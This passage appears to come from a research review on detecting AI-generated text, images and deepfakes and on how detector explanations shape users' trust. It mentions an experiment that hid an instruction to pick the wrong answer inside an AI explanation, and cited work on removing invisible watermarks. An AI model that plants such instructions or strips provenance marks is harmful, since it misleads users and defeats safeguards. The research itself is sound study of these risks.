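| Share of AI articles recognised | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1-Pro | o1-Pro, disguised as human writing |
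|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the five | 100% | 100% | 96.7% | 100% |
| Annotator 2 | 96.7% | 80.0% | 90.0% | 86.7% |
| Annotator 3 | 86.7% | 100% | 16.7% | 0% |
| GPTZero, a commercial detector | 100% | 96.7% | 76.7% | 46.7% |

Four of the five annotators kept up with o1-Pro, although they felt less sure of their answers. Annotator 3 detected 100% of Claude's articles but only 16.7% of o1-Pro's, and none once the model had instructions to sound human. Russell and colleagues explain that this annotator relied too much on informality as a sign of a human author, and o1-Pro could write informally. Annotator 2 had a similar but milder problem with Claude. This annotator looked mainly for words that AI overuses but didn't know which ones Claude prefers, and so missed a fifth of Claude's articles and mistook 30% of the human-written ones for AI.

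Constant exposure probably explains much of the difference between the two groups, because Russell and colleagues found one excellent reader, recruited four more with a similar background, and all four were also good. But the five can't have updated their cues for models they didn't know. None had used a model like o1-Pro before the test, and three who had never used Claude still caught at least 96.7% of its articles. They seem to have succeeded because they noticed many things at once, including stock vocabulary, formulaic structure, vague optimistic endings and a lack of originality, and a new model rarely changes all of these together.

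The two readers who struggled relied heavily on one kind of cue, and users of a detector that keeps highlighting "delve" or pointing at earrings could easily learn to do the same. Readers of an article also have up to a thousand words in which to find a second and third sign, unlike people judging a single portrait or a few seconds of speech. Five people are a small basis for any general claim, especially as the models they faced are now about two years old. In Shu and colleagues' more recent experiment, where GPT-5.4 was told to avoid familiar giveaways, ordinary readers without help were right 50% of the time. It is not known whether people who work with such models every day would still do much better.

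## What can an explanation show when a fake has no visible artifacts?

A generated image can have no flaws that a viewer would notice and still contain traces that software can measure. Suppose the portrait of the woman with the red ear is such an image. The detector may miss the fake and report nothing suspicious, and a user who has learned to trust visible evidence could believe the portrait is real. The detector may instead catch the fake through a pattern in the pixels and highlight in red an ear that looks normal, and the same user could reject the correct verdict. Or a language model may justify the correct verdict by describing an earring that melts into the lobe, although the earring in the picture has a clean edge, which could give the user a false idea of what fakes look like.

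### When the detector finds nothing

The more often a detector finds artifacts in fakes, the more a result of "no artifact found" should reassure the user. In an invented example, a user checks 200 images, half of them fake. The detector reports an artifact in 80% of the fakes and, wrongly, in 10% of the real images. It reports no artifact in 20 fakes and 90 real images, so an image with no reported artifact has an 18% (20 out of 110) chance of being fake.

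Now suppose that newer generators leave artifacts in only 20% of fakes. The detector finds nothing in 80 fakes and the same 90 real images, and the chance rises to 47%. In general, if π is the prevalence of fakes, *h* the share of fakes in which the detector shows an artifact and *f* the share of real images in which it does, then

chance of a fake after "no artifact found" = π(1 − *h*) / [π(1 − *h*) + (1 − π)(1 − *f*)].

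All the figures in this table are illustrative.

| Source of the fakes | Fakes with an artifact shown | Chance of a fake after "artifact found" | Chance of a fake after "no artifact found" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older generators | 80% | 89% | 18% |
| Half older, half newer | 50% | 83% | 36% |
| Newer generators | 20% | 67% | 47% |
| Generators that leave no artifacts | 10% | 50% | 50% |

In the last row, the detector reports artifacts in fakes only as often as in real images, so neither message helps the user judge whether an image is fake. A user who doesn't know that the generators have changed will keep using the figures from the first row, and will treat a 47% chance that an image is fake as 18% and a 67% chance as 89%.

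Experience might even make her more confident. The detector reported an artifact in 90 of her 200 images with the older generators, and it reports one in 30 of 200 with the newer ones. If she still believes that it catches 80% of fakes, she can explain the drop only by assuming that fakes now make up about 7% of the images. An image with no reported artifact would then have less than a 2% chance of being fake. She is also unlikely to discover the mistake, because nobody complains about a fake that passes as real, though a photographer whose genuine picture gets flagged probably will.

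Assuming that half of the images are fake may suit some users. Hany Farid, a digital forensics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates that half of the content widely viewed on the internet is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*. A picture desk or an insurer might see far fewer fakes. If only 5% of the images are fake, the switch to newer generators raises the chance that an image is fake after "no artifact found" from about 1% to 4.5%, but lowers it after "artifact found" from 30% to under 10%. Outdated trust would then mainly harm people with genuine pictures.

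The effect on users' trust is inferred from this arithmetic, not measured. To measure it, researchers would have to keep the same people and detector while changing the generator that makes the fakes.

### Newer generators and lower detection rates

The drop from 80% to 20% is invented, but a real detector can lose half its detection rate when a company updates its generator. *Beyond Generation*, a University of Kent study published in October 2026, tested six multimodal language models, none specially trained as detectors, on 50 photographs of real faces and 350 synthetic faces, 50 from each of seven generators. OpenAI's GPT-5 correctly classified 91.9% of the faces from Google's Gemini 2.5, but only 45.0% of those from its successor, Gemini 3.

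| Generator | Correct, average of six models | Correct, GPT-5.2 | Correct, GPT-5 | Correct beside a real photograph, average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux.2 Pro | 80.6% | 87.9% | 88.6% | 83.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 79.4% | 84.6% | 91.9% | 85.7% |
| GPT-Image-1 | 66.1% | 84.3% | 51.4% | 64.4% |
| Seedream 4.5 | 64.9% | 78.6% | 71.4% | 63.8% |
| Seedream 4.0 | 59.5% | 78.6% | 52.1% | 56.7% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 54.5% | 72.1% | 50.7% | 44.3% |
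| Gemini 3 | 50.4% | 65.8% | 45.0% | 43.6% |

Google's and OpenAI's newer generators were harder to detect than their older ones, but the models did slightly better on ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 than on the older Seedream 4.0. The paper's conclusion that each generation was harder to detect than the last therefore doesn't hold for ByteDance. The effect of a new generator also depends on the detector. The update from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3 halved GPT-5's score, but Gemini 3 scored 67% on faces from Gemini 2.5 and 68% on its own. Users therefore can't judge from a new generator's release alone how much less to trust a particular detector.

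These figures don't directly give the chances in the invented example, because the table has no separate false-alarm rate for real photographs. The researchers chose the models and generators in December 2025, and newer models may do better. But training a model specifically for detection doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The model trained on *XPlainVerse* explanations did far worse on fakes from new generators than on those from familiar generators.

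The last column of the table comes from a second test, in which each model was shown a real and a synthetic face side by side and had to pick the fake. Guessing would give 50%, and the models averaged 43.6% on Gemini 3's faces. Gemini 2.5 did worst on these faces, with 21.3%, so it picked the real photograph almost four times out of five. *Beyond Generation* suggests that "comparison noise" confused the model, but noise would pull the score towards 50%, not far below it. Gemini 2.5 more likely detected a real difference between the pictures but took it as evidence that the wrong one was fake, much as untrained people take regular, attractive faces for real ones.

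The real faces came from Flickr, while the synthetic ones were tidy portraits generated from instructions such as "natural window light". A model looking for flaws may have found more of them in the real photographs. If so, its explanation would list real flaws in a genuine picture, and a viewer who checked would find every one of them.

### When a correct verdict points to ordinary skin

A detector can also keep catching fakes after people can no longer see anything wrong with them. In another invented example, a detector catches 90 out of 100 fakes and wrongly flags 10 out of 100 real images. With older generators, 80 of the fakes it catches have a visible flaw in the red area. With newer ones, only 20 do. Suppose a user accepts a "fake" verdict only if she can see the flaw. She would reject 10 of the 90 correct "fake" verdicts with the older generators and 70 with the newer ones, even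 though the detector is equally accurate on both.

Her rule was sensible when she learned it. If none of the wrongly flagged real images has a visible flaw, half of the flagged images in which she saw nothing wrong used to be fake (10 of 20). With the newer generators, 88% are fake (70 of 80). She should trust these verdicts much more than before, but they look the least convincing. The new generators have made her trust the detector too little in this case, whereas they made her trust it too much in the "no artifact found" case.

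She might instead accept the verdict and conclude that ordinary ears can look suspicious. That would keep her from rejecting correct verdicts, but she might start to doubt real portraits. Players in Müller and Choong's game similarly lost trust in genuine speech, though nothing ties that loss to explanations.

Visible flaws can also disappear when platforms compress the videos that people upload. *Measuring Human–Model Alignment of Post-hoc Deepfake Evidence under Controlled Compression* (Semenova, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, tested whether a detector's evidence still matches the flaws people have noticed after compression. The test used 1,754 frames from deepfake videos in which annotators had clicked on something suspicious. Semenova compressed the videos at two strengths and ran a publicly available detector, GenD, on the original and compressed frames.

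Semenova tested which parts of a frame mattered to the detector by dividing the frame into a 7 by 7 grid, blurring one cell at a time and recording how much the detector's probability of "fake" changed in either direction. About 80% of the clicks fell in the most sensitive fifth of the cells, and compression hardly changed this share (80.0% for the originals, 82.2% after moderate compression and 80.8% after strong).

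Much of this match arises because people and detectors both concentrate on faces. When Semenova swapped the clicks between frames at random, 56% to 65% still fell in the most sensitive fifth in the two larger sets of videos. The original clicks fell there about 17 to 23 percentage points more often, which is good evidence that the detector responded to the particular places where people had noticed flaws. In the third set, with only 28 frames, the difference was not statistically significant.

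The verdicts were much less stable than the maps. In the most affected set, strong compression lowered the average probability of "fake" from 0.518 to 0.410 and changed 21.8% of the verdicts. Even before compression, GenD classified only about 40% of the frames as fake, although all of them were.

Semenova argues that detectors should therefore be tested on their evidence as well as their scores, and that a match with human clicks makes a detector easier to inspect. That seems right for developers, but a good match could mislead a viewer, because most of these maps belonged to frames that the detector had classified as real. Somebody who saw a strange mouth marked in red on the map could reasonably think that the detector had examined the problem and found it harmless. The measure also counts changes in both directions, so a mouth may be marked as sensitive because it made the detector more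 likely to classify the face as real.

Annotators clicked on the flaws they saw in the original dataset, and no one clicked again after compression. A map could still highlight a seam along the jaw that viewers of the compressed video can no longer see. Those viewers would not be able to tell this correct explanation from one that marks ordinary skin in red. The test left out fakes that had no visible flaw even before compression, because without clicks there was nothing to compare the maps with.

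### When a sentence describes a flaw that isn't there

When a heat map highlights a normal ear, the viewer can still conclude that there is nothing to see. A language model asked for reasons, however, will usually give some, and if the fake has no visible flaws, any visible flaws it describes are invented. In TriDF and EviDet, most of the explanations mentioned at least one artifact that annotators hadn't recorded, even though those fakes had recorded flaws to describe.

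A user who looks for the melted earring the model described and finds a clean one may reject a correct verdict, or she may persuade herself that the model meant a slight shadow under the earring. If she doesn't look, she accepts the correct verdict but also learns to trust detailed descriptions, which will mislead her when the model describes a flaw in a genuine picture.

*Beyond Generation* gives a more optimistic account of models' reasons. The researchers took ten of the images, five real and five synthetic, and had each model judge every image five times and explain its answers. One researcher compared the explanations with the pictures. The best model, GPT-5.2, gave a correct verdict with reasonable grounds in 45 of 48 usable cases, and the weakest, GPT-4o, in 28. The researcher found no invented flaws, and the team infer that the models were doing genuine forensic reasoning.

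Part of the contrast with TriDF probably comes from how the researchers counted. TriDF compares an answer with a fixed list of artifacts, so naming a flaw that the annotators overlooked counts against the model. The Kent researcher only had to decide whether a reason was fair, and the reasons included blurred backgrounds and unnatural textures. Like the blurred jawline in the earlier example, a blurred background can be present without indicating a fake, since many portrait photographers blur the background on purpose.

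The audit's categories also made invented flaws hard to find in wrong verdicts, where they would do the most harm. An explanation counted as a hallucination only if the verdict was correct and the flaw did not exist. Wrong verdicts went into a separate category whatever their reasons. Coherent reasons make a wrong verdict harder for a user to notice, but the paper reports that the reasons for these verdicts were coherent and treats this as reassuring. It recommends using several auditors in future and acknowledges that the models' internal reasoning remains inaccessible.

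Whether a fake has visible artifacts depends partly on who is looking, as one image in the audit shows. Four of the six models called a face from GPT-Image-1.5 real in all five runs. Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 identified it as synthetic and pointed to inconsistent blurring in the hair and an implausible background. An explanation can help with a fake like this by directing a viewer to a flaw she would have missed. But the same explanation would be useless or even harmful if the hair and background were fine, and she could not tell from the explanation alone whether they were.

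### Evidence that only instruments can measure

An explanation can cite artifacts that are measurable but not visible. Scientific American's *A deepfake can ruin you before breakfast* is an interview with Farid, whose company GetReal analyses files and video calls. He says he looks for traces that many generators share and that can still be measured after a file is resized or recompressed. In court, he explains that his team looked for specific artifacts and found them, instead of telling the jury that a computer classified the recording as fake.

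This kind of explanation is like a laboratory result. Jurors can't confirm it by looking at the recording, as they might with a red patch over an ear, but another expert can repeat the measurement, and a lawyer can ask how often the same trace turns up in genuine recordings. Jurors have to trust the method rather than the picture, and that trust is justified only if somebody has tested the method on material like the recording in question. Farid considers keeping false positives low the hardest part, and warns that people will ignore a tool that keeps flagging real callers, as they ignore car alarms.

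Farid's recent statements suggest that even experts can no longer rely on looking. PYMNTS's *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities* (2026), which summarises a New York Times profile from June, reports that he has begun to fail his own tests and quotes him as saying, "I feel like I'm going blind." In July, WBUR's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026) reported that he no longer trusts his own eyes to verify images or video. If Farid can't see what is wrong with a face, a heat map is unlikely to make it obvious to someone reading the news on a phone.

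Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026), a page for the same broadcast, summarises Farid as saying that deepfakes have also become good enough to evade tools he created. The summary doesn't name the tools or give a failure rate, so the size of the problem is unclear. PYMNTS reports that Farid told students at Berkeley he remained confident in his abilities. Both could be true if individual tools fail but a full investigation, which can combine several kinds of evidence, still succeeds.

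Farid worried about time in that lecture. He said that the half-life of an average social media post is under 90 seconds and that "within 20 minutes, the whole ballgame's basically over". A careful explanation of a trace that no viewer can see may therefore help a court but come too late for nearly everyone who watched the video.

A watermark is a quicker kind of invisible evidence. Google's SynthID changes an image's pixels in a way that people can't see but software can recognise, and an explanation could report that the software found it. But finding no watermark, like finding no artifact, doesn't show that an image is real. Other generators may not add the mark, and *Beyond Generation* cites research in which attackers removed invisible watermarks without visibly damaging the image.

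The same study tested whether Gemini relies on watermarks when it judges Google's own images. Gemini recognised 100% of the images with Google's small visible "sparkle" logo, and 90% after the researchers cropped out the logo but left SynthID in place. When they also disrupted SynthID by passing the images through a second generator, Gemini again recognised 100%. The researchers infer that Gemini doesn't need watermarks and that SynthID may hide some of the flaws Gemini looks for. But the second generator may have added flaws or strengthened existing ones, as they partly concede, so the result is weak evidence about images straight from Google.

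### Training detectors on what people notice

Hrvatič, Peer and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson from changing generators. *I-SPAI*, their paper for a 2026 biometrics conference, proposes teaching detectors to look at faces more as people do. Detectors often learn the pixel-level traces of particular generators and fail when those traces disappear. People notice things like an unnatural hairline or illogical lighting, which don't depend on which software made the face. The researchers argue that these judgments should therefore be a more stable guide. If they are right, people might also be able to check the reasons for the decisions of detectors trained this way.

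Hrvatič and colleagues made 2,880 pairs of images. Each pair had a frame from a real video and a copy in which software had blended a slightly altered version of the face onto the original. The 435 participants picked the fake in each pair, marked suspicious areas on a 10 by 10 grid and chose the kind of flaw they saw: texture, colour, a visible boundary, or a misplaced feature such as an eye. The researchers then trained several versions of a detector on these answers and tested them on four collections of deepfakes not used in training.

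| What the detector learned from people | Average AUC on the four collections |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.812 |
| Suspicious areas, with the verdict based on the predicted areas | 0.822 |
| Kinds of flaw | 0.817 |
| Suspicious areas, predicted separately from the verdict | 0.815 |
| Suspicious areas, through a penalty for looking elsewhere | 0.804 |

The best version gained 0.010, which is small given that each average has a standard error of about 0.006. The versions trained on human answers also received an extra round of training on blended images, so even this small gain may not come entirely from the annotations. Without that extra round, learning the kinds of flaw lowered the average to 0.798. The penalty in the last row comes from CYBORG, an earlier method that Boyd and Tinsley helped to develop.

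Hrvatič and colleagues present the study as a comparison of training methods, not as a competitive detector, and attribute some of the weak results to sparse data. Most images had only about two annotations, which made the maps blocky and unreliable. More annotations could help, but the four test collections date from 2019 to 2021, so even a larger gain on them would not show that the method works on fakes from current generators.

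The best version's maps didn't give people much to check, either. The detector mostly highlighted the background when it judged a face real, and it did not reliably highlight the altered area when it judged a face fake. Training on people's marks had improved its scores a little but had not made its maps resemble what people see.

The larger problem is that the method needs fakes with flaws that people can find. Participants picked the right image 84% of the time, well above the 58% to 75% that Hrvatič and colleagues cite as typical for deepfakes. This is probably because the blended faces had unusually visible seams and the participants had seen examples beforehand. If a fake looked right to all 435 participants, they could mark only the imperfections of an ordinary face.

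## Why do explanations persuade, and what keeps trust in line with accuracy?

A moderator may accept a bad explanation because she didn't read it, had no way to check it, never saw the case against it or didn't know how often the detector fails. Each cause suggests a different remedy. Few experiments have tested these remedies with detectors of synthetic media, so much of the evidence comes from people predicting student dropout, diagnosing patients or looking at photographs of moles. That evidence may not apply to synthetic media, because people can do some of these tasks reasonably well alone, while many can't recognise a good fake.

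### People who already agree rarely study the reasons

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked 283 people to predict whether Portuguese university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a first choice from a table of grades, debts and family background, then saw an AI's suggestion and made a final choice. Most also saw an explanation of which facts had counted for or against the student. In one explanation the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of the people who saw that explanation didn't follow the instruction.

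Some participants may have read the hidden instruction and refused to follow it, since that meant giving an answer that both they and the AI thought was wrong. But the timings suggest that people read little. In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and its explanation. They took a little over half as long when the AI agreed with their first choice as when it disagreed, and it agreed with everyone on the task with the hidden instruction. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people may study an explanation only when they expect to learn something from it.

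That saves time, but it fails when the person and the AI make the same mistake. Suppose a picture editor thinks a genuine photograph looks fake, and the detector also labels it fake. The heat map might show that the detector reacted to the agency's logo, but the editor has little reason to check the map.

Skimming did not obviously make the dropout predictions less accurate. Final answers given in under two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% of those that took more than 20 seconds, probably because people took longer over hard cases. Overall accuracy rose from 65.5% before the AI's suggestion to 72.3% after it. The AI was right 73% of the time, so people got most of the improvement they would have got by always following it, without reading closely.

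One remedy is to make people decide before they see the AI's answer. Spillner and colleagues describe an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) that compared an ordinary explanation with this and two other ways of making people think for themselves, which psychologists call cognitive forcing. These designs reduced over-reliance more than the explanation did, but participants liked them less. The experiment didn't involve a detector. In the dropout study, everybody decided first, but that didn't get them to read the hidden instruction. Deciding first may help people hold on to their own judgment without making them more interested in the AI's reasons.

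People may gain little by sticking to their own judgment when they use a detector. Participants in the second caricature study by Josephs and colleagues decided before seeing the detector's verdict, then rejected more than a third of its correct "fake" verdicts. Spillner and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people who decided first agreed with the AI less often. Agreeing less often protects people from a bad detector's errors, but it makes them less accurate when the detector is good.

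### Checking has to be cheap

Even careful readers can't catch a mistake that the explanation gives them no way to check. Two experiments, neither of which used a detector, had different results. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduced over-reliance in maze tasks when they made the AI's answer much easier to check than the maze was to solve.

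The two results are consistent if people weigh the effort of checking against the risk of being wrong. A person can follow a route drawn through a maze in a few seconds, and if it runs through a wall, the AI is wrong. Highlighted words in a review don't give people a similar way to check the AI's answer. Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025), in *Show Me the Work*, cite a similar failure in automated fact-checking, where neither highlighted features nor examples changed how true people thought a news story was, but both made people over-rely on the AI when its prediction was wrong.

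Some explanations of synthetic media are easy to check and others are not. A sixth finger is like the wall in the maze, because anyone can count. A patch of red over ordinary skin is harder to verify, more like the highlighted words. If the effort of checking determines how much people over-rely on a detector, the same style of explanation could reduce over-reliance for crude fakes and increase it for good ones. No experiment has tested this prediction directly. The nearest evidence comes from *Show me the evidence*, where the source documents were easy to check and explanations did not significantly increase the use of wrong verdicts.

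### Giving reasons against the verdict

A detector's explanation normally gives reasons for the verdict and leaves the user to think of objections. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested an assistant that supplied objections when people trusted it too much. Laypeople answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and answered again. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

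Doctors were more likely to accept the AI's diagnoses when they trusted it more, whether those diagnoses were right or wrong. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. These figures cover only cases in which the doctor's first diagnosis differed from the AI's, so accepting the AI's diagnosis always meant changing their own.

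The assistant then gave reasons for its answer when the user's trust was low, and reasons why its answer might be wrong (a counter-explanation) when trust was high. This cut inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved accuracy by up to 20%. Both figures are the best results across several settings, with only 20 doctors or 30 laypeople in each condition. Forcing people to pause also reduced over-reliance, but not under-reliance.

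A detector could also give reasons to doubt its own verdict. Next to "the jawline is blurred", it might add that video compression often blurs the jawlines of real people. In a fact-checking study by Si and colleagues, people followed ChatGPT's mistakes less often after reading its arguments on both sides.

But the assistant in *Adjust for Trust* worked under two conditions that a detector usually lacks. First, participants reported how much they trusted it after every problem. Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to infer trust from people's behaviour, but none of their methods was accurate enough. Second, participants learned the correct answer each time, which gave them a reason to change their trust, whereas a moderator who removes a video seldom finds out whether it was fake.

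The other difference is in how good people are at the task. Laypeople answered 67% of the science questions correctly alone, and the AI was right about 71% of the time when its stated confidence was accurate. If their errors were independent, the AI would be right in only about 55% of their disagreements, so an objection that made people keep their own answers would reduce accuracy only slightly, even if it worked equally well whether the AI was right or wrong. But if a viewer can only guess and a detector is right 90% of the time, the detector would be right in 90% of their disagreements. An objection that made her equally likely to keep her answer in all of them would preserve nine mistakes for every one it prevented. For such viewers, a counter-explanation has to be more convincing when the detector is wrong, and nobody has shown that it would be.

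### Telling people how the detector fails

People might also judge verdicts better if they knew the detector's weaknesses. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, a preregistered experiment with 418 people in Britain. An AI rated photographs of moles for the risk of melanoma. For each mole, participants saw the risk score, a heat map and a reliability score, which measured how familiar this kind of image was to the AI.

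The five groups differed only in their introduction to the system. The first saw no examples. The second saw two confident predictions, the third saw two unconfident ones, and the fourth saw one of each. The fifth also saw one of each, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's prediction even though the mole was the same. For each of 15 cases, everyone then rated how much they trusted the prediction, how trustworthy it was and how accurate they thought it was.

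The examples made little difference, and confident examples had the same effect as unconfident ones. Ventura and colleagues then measured how far people's ratings lay from six benchmarks of the AI's real performance. The group that learned about the weakness differed significantly from the group without examples on three of the six benchmarks for trust and four for estimated accuracy. On a general trust questionnaire, the two groups did not differ after the researchers adjusted for pre-existing differences. The researchers call the effect on individual cases reliable in the abstract but inconsistent in the discussion, and the second description seems closer to the results.

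Experience with the 15 cases did not improve calibration either, as might be expected, since participants never learned which predictions were right. Ventura and colleagues nevertheless think that people noticed how good the AI was in the cases they saw. Each person received one of five sets of cases, and the AI did better on some sets than on others. The set explained about 31% of the variation in the distance between trust and performance, but only about 6% of the variation in trust itself. This pattern could arise even if nobody noticed how good the AI was. Suppose everyone's trust stayed at 70 while the AI was right in 60% of one set and 90% of another. The distance would be 10 points for the first set and 20 for the second, purely because the AI's performance differed.

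The experiment also measured only what participants said about the predictions, which they never had to accept or reject. Their ratings of trust, trustworthiness and accuracy had correlations of 0.87 to 0.93, so asking about all three probably adds little. The reliability score may be the most useful idea here for detectors, since it could warn users that a picture is unlike anything in the training data. But every participant saw the score, so the experiment can't show whether it helped.

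*Effect of AI Performance, Perceived Risk, and Trust on Human Dependence* used deepfakes to test how people respond to a stated error rate. Participants judged 32 faces with each of two AIs. The researchers told them that one had a false positive rate of 3% and the other 30%. In reality there was no AI, and both sets of verdicts were wrong half the time, so the experiment did not test whether people notice a real error rate. Half of the 390 people in the analysis had first read about a fake kidnapping and a case of cyberbullying, which the researchers hoped would make deepfakes seem more dangerous.

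| Verdicts that people followed | Stated false positive rate of 3% | Stated false positive rate of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| "Fake", no reading beforehand | 59% | 53% |
| "Fake", after reading about harms | 57% | 63% |
| "Real", no reading beforehand | 67% | 74% |
| "Real", after reading about harms | 70% | 72% |

Without the reading, people followed fewer "fake" verdicts from the AI that was said to raise more false alarms, as one would hope, but after the reading they followed more. The researchers explain that people who feel at risk prefer a detector that errs on the side of caution. Yet the reading had not made deepfakes seem any riskier (4.78 out of 7 with it and 4.90 without), so it is unclear what reversed the result. Averaged across the two groups, people followed 58% of "fake" verdicts at either stated rate, so the warning about false alarms had no overall effect on how often people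 followed the verdicts it concerned.

It did make people somewhat more willing to accept the verdict "real". Whether this was sensible depends on how many fakes they assumed each AI missed. If both AIs caught the same share of fakes, a "real" verdict from the one with more false alarms would deserve slightly less trust. But the researchers suggest that people may have assumed an AI that flags so many pictures misses few fakes. People who are told only one error rate are left to guess the other.

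The wording of the instructions probably didn't help. They illustrated the 30% rate by saying that 30 of every 100 photographs identified as fake were real, which is a different quantity, and they put "only" before the figure. Turnitin's product officer made the same mistake about highlighted sentences. If researchers and vendors confuse the two quantities, users can't be expected to distinguish them.

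Telling people a detector's overall accuracy has had mixed results. In Lai and Tan's experiment on hotel reviews, it helped about as much as highlighting words, but in Boyd and colleagues' experiment on faces, the differences were too small to rely on. Accuracy figures also go out of date when generators change. CJR's *What Journalists Should Know About Deepfake Detection in 2025* (2025) quotes researchers at WITNESS, a human-rights organisation, who say that a detector's results are hard to interpret without knowing what it was trained to detect, what data it was trained on, and when it was last updated.

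### People also ignore good detectors

These remedies mostly aim to make people more careful, which is the wrong aim for people who already reject too many correct verdicts. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, found people doing this in lie detection. Their 373 participants read short accounts of accidents, operations and missed deadlines, half of them deceptive. A slider running from certainly deceptive to certainly truthful showed an invented AI's verdict and confidence, and participants gave their own judgment on an identical slider.

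Participants knew whether the AI was 54% or 89% accurate. With the more accurate AI, they distinguished lies from true accounts with an AUC of 0.76, while the AI alone achieved 0.90. With the less accurate AI, they achieved 0.57, which was not significantly different from the AI's 0.54. Participants therefore relied more on the more accurate AI, but they would have done much better by copying its slider ratings.

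Participants were especially reluctant to accept the AI's accusations of deception. On a 100-point scale, they moved its "deceptive" verdicts about 19 points towards "truthful" on average, and its "truthful" verdicts about 5 points towards "deceptive". The more confident the accusation, the further they moved from it. This is partly arithmetic, because a slider left near the middle is much further from a very confident verdict than from a hesitant one. But arithmetic doesn't explain the whole result, since participants' distance from "truthful" verdicts did not grow significantly with the AI's confidence.

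Overconfidence is one likely reason people deviated from the AI's advice. Even participants who knew that the AI was 89% accurate rated their own performance slightly above the AI's, and people who thought more highly of themselves deviated more. In earlier research, laypeople detected lies at about chance level. The experiment had no group without an AI, so it can't show how much the advice helped, and it didn't test explanations.

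Two findings that Loconte and colleagues cite suggest that the problem isn't limited to lies. A meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) found that combining people with AI tends to help when people are better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI is better. In another meta-analysis, adding explanations to the AI's prediction did not clearly improve decisions. Good detectors are better than people at spotting high-quality fakes, so viewers can easily make the results worse. For example, Boyd and colleagues' participants scored 65% with a detector that they knew was 90% accurate.

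If people treat an accurate detector this way, then under the agreement model a more persuasive explanation will make their judgments more accurate, even if they learn nothing from it about the detector's errors. This is the best argument for persuasive explanations, and people who worry about over-reliance tend to underrate it.

Still, accuracy counts a false accusation and a missed fake equally. If wrongly dismissing a genuine recording does nine times as much harm as believing a fake, people should act on a "fake" verdict only where at least 90% of such verdicts are right. A detector that is 89% accurate when half the items are fake would fall well short of that threshold where fakes are rare. Participants in the lie-detection study may have kept their usual, sensible reluctance to accuse people, even though there was no reason for it in the laboratory. Loconte and colleagues mention the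 social consequences of calling somebody a liar.

Laboratory studies may also exaggerate how much people resist a detector in practice, because most experiments on detectors gave verdicts to people who hadn't asked for them. In an earlier experiment on lie detection by von Schenk and colleagues (2024), some participants always saw the algorithm's prediction and others could ask for it. Those who asked for it and used it were more likely to follow an accusation than those who saw it without asking. A teacher who uploads an essay to a detector is also asking for a prediction, usually because she is already suspicious.

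How much people rely on advice also depends on who gives it. *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* reports that people trying to recognise fake news written by GPT-2 relied more on ChatGPT than on other participants. In a further experiment in 2025, participants relied more on linguistic experts than on ChatGPT. Relying on advice improved their results mainly when the advice was good.

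### Journalists with a detector

The best evidence on professionals comes from a role-playing exercise called Dungeons & Deepfakes. Researchers at the University of Mississippi and Rochester Institute of Technology gave 24 American journalists invented breaking news stories and asked them to decide how to verify a video and whether to publish. The journalists could use DeFake, a detector the researchers had built for the profession. The University of Mississippi's *Researchers Study How Deepfake Detection Tools Influence Journalists* reports that the journalists usually began with traditional methods, such as calling established sources, and might turn to the detector when they ran into an obstacle or were short of time. They checked videos more thoroughly when the social or political stakes were high.

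So journalists often used the detector when other evidence was missing, which is also when they had the least to compare its result with. According to the passages from the study that CJR quotes, a few relied on it too much, especially when its result matched their first impression or when their other checks had been inconclusive. When the result contradicted their other checks, they became less certain, and some became suspicious of other characters in the story.

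In the dropout study by Spillner and colleagues, people spent the least time on explanations that backed their first choice, which may explain why agreement was so risky. The study also reveals a gap in how reliance is usually measured, since researchers often count only the cases where someone changes their answer to match the AI. If a journalist thinks a video is genuine and cancels a call to check it because the detector agrees, she has relied on the detector without changing her answer. If the detector is wrong, she may publish a fake that the call would have exposed.

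The exercise involved only 24 people, and the tool's own developers ran it. Even so, they advised against releasing such detectors until journalists better understand their limits. They also want developers to describe the conditions in which a tool works best and worst, and to warn users about problems such as poor lighting and heavy compression. Ventura and colleagues tested a similar warning, about blurred and brightened photographs of moles, and got inconsistent results.

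The team later also ran the exercise with journalists in Bangladesh. In both countries, journalists' use of the detector depended on time pressure, the importance of the story and whether somebody had already raised a suspicion. The researchers saw both automation bias, the tendency to defer to software, and confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Confirmation bias is harder to correct with an explanation, because a journalist who hopes that a damaging video is genuine can find support in a clean heat map as easily as in a score alone.

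Professionals tend to want explanations they can check and pass on. In Warren and colleagues' interviews, ten fact-checkers from five continents wanted to follow the path from evidence to verdict, see the specific evidence and know where it was uncertain or incomplete. Those interviews concerned automated fact-checking in general, but *From Trust to Truth* (2025), which covers fact-checkers in Germany and Ukraine, deals more directly with manipulated media. It reports that a probability alone is not enough for people who need concrete evidence, and that marking exactly where an image or video shows traces of manipulation would let them check it quickly and use it in the published fact-check.

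That request is reasonable if the mark shows a seam anyone can see. It is riskier if the mark shows only where the detector was sensitive, because printing the heat map in a fact-check presents it to readers as proof. Readers are even less able than the fact-checker to tell whether the map is faithful. The fact-checker could instead treat the map as a lead and look for the original footage before publishing.

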